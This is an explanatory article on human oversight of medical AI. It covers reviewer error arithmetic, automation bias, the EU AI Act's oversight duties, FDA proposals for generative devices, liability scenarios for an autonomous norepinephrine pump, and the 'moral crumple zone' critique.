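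The third row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on review. Across the 60 g-AMIE cases, the reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 and made them worse in 13. The researchers suspect that reviewers and graders wanted different things from a note. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a grader might have marked the shorter version down. This could account for some of the 13 cases, but not for why the edits improved so few diagnoses.

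Reviewers were good at removing invented or misremembered details, which appeared in about one in eight of g-AMIE's notes and slightly more often in the humans' notes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch such an error by comparing the note with the transcript.

The reviewers did less well when they had to judge whether the plan was right. Independent physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They usually disagreed because the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately, and seldom because the notes contained too little information. However, g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the "red flag" symptoms listed for the scenarios, although even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them.

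The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the study is a poor guide to how they compare with AI in ordinary practice. It also included no planted errors, which would have shown more precisely what share of errors reviewers catch.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose that a device makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 12 of the 20 errors, which would be a respectable result. But she also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 29 errors. After her review, about 37 decisions are wrong instead of 20.

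The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any review. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Here, she would have done more harm than good if she had overturned more than 12 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1.2%. The next table shows the same reviewer checking less accurate devices.

| Wrong decisions before review, per 1,000 | Corrected (60% of wrong ones) | Spoiled (3% of right ones) | Wrong decisions after review |
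|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| 48 | 29 | 29 | 48 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |

A clinician with the same level of skill helps a lot when she reviews the worst device's decisions and does harm when she reviews the best one's. Reviewers therefore have to become more careful about overturning decisions as devices improve.

She would also do better if she reviewed fewer cases. Suppose the device with 20 errors flags its 100 least certain decisions, which include 15 of the errors. If she reviews only these, she corrects 9 errors and spoils about 3 correct decisions, leaving 14 errors in total. The gain depends on how well the device's uncertainty predicts its errors, and nobody would catch the 5 errors it didn't flag.

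Some errors also do more harm than others. If the 12 corrected decisions would each have caused a dangerous bleed, and the 29 spoiled ones each led to an unnecessary blood test, the review is worthwhile. A reviewer can do less harm by asking for more information instead of reversing a decision. Review after the fact helps only if someone can still undo the decision or treat its effects.

Agreement rates such as those from Utah can't show whether review helps, because they don't indicate whether the software or the physician was right when the two disagreed. To determine that, researchers need an independent standard, such as the patient's later diagnosis.

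One randomised trial provides weak evidence that physicians discard good advice. Sánchez describes the trial, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not measure which happened.

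Even a careful reviewer will miss some failures because they appear only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse who receives one alert at a time can't calculate these rates, so a hospital needs someone to compare all the alerts with what happened to the patients.

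### How well the remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In the trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course, planted errors still misled them. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse.

A more specific idea is to plant errors during training, so that people see the automation fail before they come to rely on it. At least one experiment outside medicine found that this changes how people later use a decision aid. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, and the trials that planted errors in medical AI advice did so to test physicians, not to train them. The FDA suggests simulator sessions with failed automation for closed-loop devices. These sessions are therefore sensible, but unproven in clinicians.

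Explanations of the software's answers have had mixed results. Revealing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers on the physicians who diagnosed rare blood diseases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez gives a plausible reason: many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and can be persuasive without reflecting how the software reached its answer.

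Sánchez is more hopeful about displays of uncertainty, which show how confident the software is in each answer, but cites no trial in which they helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Research outside medicine suggests that people recover better from failures when a display shows an automated system's goals, reasoning and uncertainty. A display of uncertainty can help only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. For example, an insulin pump that displayed 95% confidence in a false glucose reading would make matters worse.

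In 1983 Bainbridge recommended periods of manual practice, but the evidence for them is indirect. The Polish study suggests that endoscopists may need regular sessions without AI, but it did not test whether such sessions restore detection. The meta-analysis supports keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. A nurse would then sometimes set the pump's rate herself, though nobody has established how often she would need to. Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unassisted performance, which would at least show a hospital whether it has a problem.

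Making advice easier to check may be more promising than any of these. In mammography and colonoscopy, where AI has helped most, the software points to a spot on an image, which the doctor can check in a few seconds. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this explains the difference in results, though no trial has tested the idea. It would also fit the g-AMIE study, in which reviewers reliably corrected details they could find in the transcript but often judged the plan poorly.

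## What law and regulators ask of the supervising clinician

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI and lists what the overseer must be able to do, even though people who review a machine's work often miss its errors and sometimes add their own. The United States has no general requirement of this kind. The FDA reviews devices, the states license clinicians, and if a patient is injured, a court may have to decide who should have prevented it.

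### What the maker must build in

The AI Act calls the maker of a system its "provider" and the hospital that uses it the "deployer". Article 14 sets out the maker's duties, and Article 26 sets out the hospital's.

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 require the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent harm from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build safeguards into the device or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. For example, a blood-pressure pump might have a built-in alarm for implausible readings and come with instructions to check the pressure with an arm cuff every hour.

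The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases each one and applies it to a nurse in charge of a pump that adjusts norepinephrine by itself.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that a clotting catheter can give false readings, and can see recent doses |
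| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She keeps checking after months without a fault |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a measured pressure from a predicted one |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can set the rate by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the automatic control without cutting off the drug |

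The fifth paragraph concerns biometric identification and does not affect medical devices.

Clause (e) is hard to satisfy when the device acts faster than a person can. In RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, Koen Cobbaert gives the example of an eye-surgery robot that may be safer with the human out of the loop, because the surgeon cannot sense enough or decide well enough to intervene. He recommends continuous oversight combined with periodic retrospective review. Article 14 may allow this, since it requires only proportionate oversight. But it also requires that oversight be effective during use, and a retrospective review comes too late to protect the patient being operated on.

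*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds a different weakness in clause (b), which is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act does too little about design and working conditions, which contribute to overreliance too. The experiments support this concern, since planted errors misled even trained physicians. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a pump has a stop button, but would have to stage a failure to learn whether nurses press it in time.

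### What the hospital must provide

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals are used to requiring competence and training, but authority may be harder to provide. For example, a nurse may understand what is wrong with the pump but have to telephone a physician before switching it off. Support presumably includes time, but the Act sets no limit on how many devices one person may oversee.

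The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If the system may be dangerous, the hospital must suspend its use and alert the maker and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A careful hospital would keep them longer, because an injured patient may not find a lawyer in that time.

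These duties apply only to AI. The Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so an implantable defibrillator with fixed thresholds may fall outside the Act, even though it acts too quickly for clinicians to intervene. The Act generally classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as with the X-ray software ChestLink.

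The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The earlier date also applies to software for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital could have to meet both deadlines.

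In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. Systems already on the market may have a grace period until their design changes significantly.

### Regulating the device or the doctor

In the United States, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA then has authority over the product but not over how doctors practise. States license doctors, and state medical boards can restrict or revoke their licences.

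The division between regulating products and regulating doctors is clear enough when a device supplies information and a doctor decides. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low, the product is at fault, and if a doctor ignores a correct reading, a medical board can investigate her. Software that reports an X-ray by itself both supplies the information and makes the decision. The FDA can act if the software is faulty, but it doesn't normally judge whether one patient received good care. A medical board does, but it can't revoke the software's licence because software doesn't have one.

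Under federal law, some decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's new discussion paper contains the same idea. Software that acts before anyone reviews its reasoning should therefore fall more clearly under the FDA's authority. Yet the FDA has so far left regulation of Doctronic's prescription renewals to Utah, which treats the software more like a doctor than a device.

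At a meeting on generative AI, the FDA's advisers disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, RAPS reported. Some lawyers have since raised doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Examining a device like a clinician

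In its discussion paper, the FDA proposed rating functions by independence and severity of harm, and also considered how to test devices that use generative AI. Testers usually run software on a representative sample of inputs, but a device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs for this. People who examine doctors face a similar problem, since no exam can cover every patient a doctor might meet. The FDA is therefore considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

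The first stage, benchmarking, resembles the written exam. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. Testers would also check two things that matter particularly to a supervisor: whether how the device communicates encourages automation bias, and whether a system that carries out several steps pauses for a human before an irreversible one.

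In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the maker could run the device on past cases or in a live clinic with its output hidden from staff. It could also use patient actors, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. If a question has no single right answer, the device might be judged against a panel's consensus or "a median clinician in practice".

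The comparison with clinicians has limits. Unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, a device may change within days of being tested if the company that supplies its underlying model alters it. The FDA suggests retesting devices after changes and asks how makers could detect changes by their suppliers. A device could also pass every benchmark and still be hard to supervise, and only tests with its intended users would reveal this.

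### Relying more on monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the options for monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for a decline in performance. Other software might do some of this monitoring, but someone would have to evaluate that software too.

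Innolitics supports lighter requirements before launch in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a device at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but the argument is reasonable for devices that change often. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will make this trade. The agency has offered similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She thinks the monitoring proposals may also require new legal powers.

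Nobody completed the two studies of Sedasys that the FDA wanted after approval, which shows the risk of relying on promised studies. The machine's strict conditions of use stayed in place, so patients' safety did not depend on the missing results. If the FDA had accepted weaker evidence at the start, patients would have faced extra risk while the studies stalled.

Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. It notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued key guidance only years later.

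### Who should answer for the device

In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients, health organisations and manufacturers commented on the FDA's paper. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) describes this as a lobbying campaign.

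These groups have an obvious interest in moving liability elsewhere, but their argument is partly right. A doctor cannot inspect a model's training data or retest the model after each update. However, developers don't always find their own products' faults; independent researchers, for example, showed how poorly the Epic Sepsis Model performed. And only the hospital knows how many pumps each nurse is watching.

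The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sided more with the manufacturers. It warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment, though it also wanted the rules to be designed with clinician oversight at their center. In February, the American Hospital Association had already asked the government for risk-based standards for monitoring AI devices in use, according to *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA has not yet decided how to divide that monitoring among makers, clinicians and hospitals.

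Some academics propose licensing the AI itself. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two such studies, which propose training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state concerned had authorised it, which would at least make each regulator's role explicit.

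Licensing the software would give a regulator the power to judge how it performs in practice and to suspend it. But the regulator might hesitate to suspend widely used software because, unlike suspending one doctor, doing so could affect thousands of clinics on the same day, some of which might no longer have enough staff to do the work. Even with licensing, the law would have to determine who pays compensation.

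### One injury, three degrees of autonomy

No court appears to have ruled on who is at fault when a medical AI acts without a clinician's approval and injures a patient, so lawyers have to apply older rules by analogy. In American negligence law, the patient generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures in training, staffing and choosing equipment. Under product liability law, the manufacturer is liable for defective products and inadequate warnings. The details vary by state.

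Suppose a patient's arterial catheter slowly clots and starts to read too low. The norepinephrine rate goes up in response. The monitor shows the target pressure, but the true pressure is dangerously high, and the patient has a brain bleed. An arm cuff would have revealed the error.

| | Pump recommends each rate and the nurse accepts | Pump sets the rate and the nurse checks hourly | Pump runs alone and the nurse answers alarms |
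|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Exposed if a careful nurse would have doubted the reading | Exposed if she skipped a check that would have caught it | Little exposure unless she ignored an alarm or an obvious sign |
| Hospital | Answers for her negligence, and for poor training | Also exposed if it gave her too many patients to check | Exposed for adopting the pump without adequate safeguards |
| Maker | Can argue that she made the final decision | Exposed if the pump should have detected the clot | Most exposed, because its design replaced her judgement |

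In the first case, the nurse's approval is the maker's best defence, but the design may still be defective if the screen hid the distorted pressure signal that would have warned her. In the second, much depends on whether her lapse caused the injury. If she missed the two o'clock check but the catheter didn't start to clot until half past two, the missed check did not cause it. In the third, she may have had no reason to look, so the patient's lawyer will probably focus on the maker and the hospital.

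In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. Most devices reach the market by easier routes, and their makers get much less protection from lawsuits. A highly autonomous pump might need premarket approval because of its risks. Its maker could then be harder to sue than the maker of a simpler pump, leaving an injured patient to sue the hospital and the nurse.

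In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's supreme court ruled on the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control. It held that the manufacturer had to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot about its dangers, because the hospital needed the warnings to decide who was fit to use it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital choosing clinicians to supervise an autonomous device, but no court seems to have extended it that far.

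European law is shifting liability toward the maker. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The patient in the third case would therefore have an easier claim against the maker, although it is not yet clear how courts will apply the presumption to medical AI.

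### The supervisor as crumple zone

The main objection to nominal supervision gets its name from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the technology, even though they had little control over it.

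The clearest legal example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case shows how unevenly blame can fall when a company asks someone to watch a machine that rarely requires intervention, although the driver was at fault, so it isn't evidence that courts punish blameless supervisors.

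Medicine could have weaker supervisors than that driver, who could at least see the road and brake. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, physicians would be named on renewals they had not seen and could not stop. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

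The argument for requiring someone at the bedside to have authority over a pump is that the pump responds only to what its sensors measure. It cannot detect that the patient is bleeding into the sheets, or take into account the family's report that he would not have wanted further treatment. If nobody present can override it, a nurse who notices the blood has to find someone who can.

This is a good argument for giving the nurse authority, but not for blaming her for whatever the pump does. She can have the power to stop the pump at any moment and still answer only for what a careful nurse with the same information, training and workload could have noticed and prevented. Negligence law already uses roughly this standard. The danger is that a warning sign that was one of forty readings at three in the morning will look obvious in hindsight, especially when a lawyer enlarges it for a jury.

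Elish's objection is therefore strongest where a hospital or company names a supervisor without giving her the means to supervise. The competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires are a reasonable remedy if hospitals treat them as conditions for using the device. If a night shift has too few staff to do the hourly cuff checks, the hospital should turn off the automatic control or find another nurse. Leaving the pump running with the supervising nurse's name on the chart would protect the hospital and the company, but not her or the patient.
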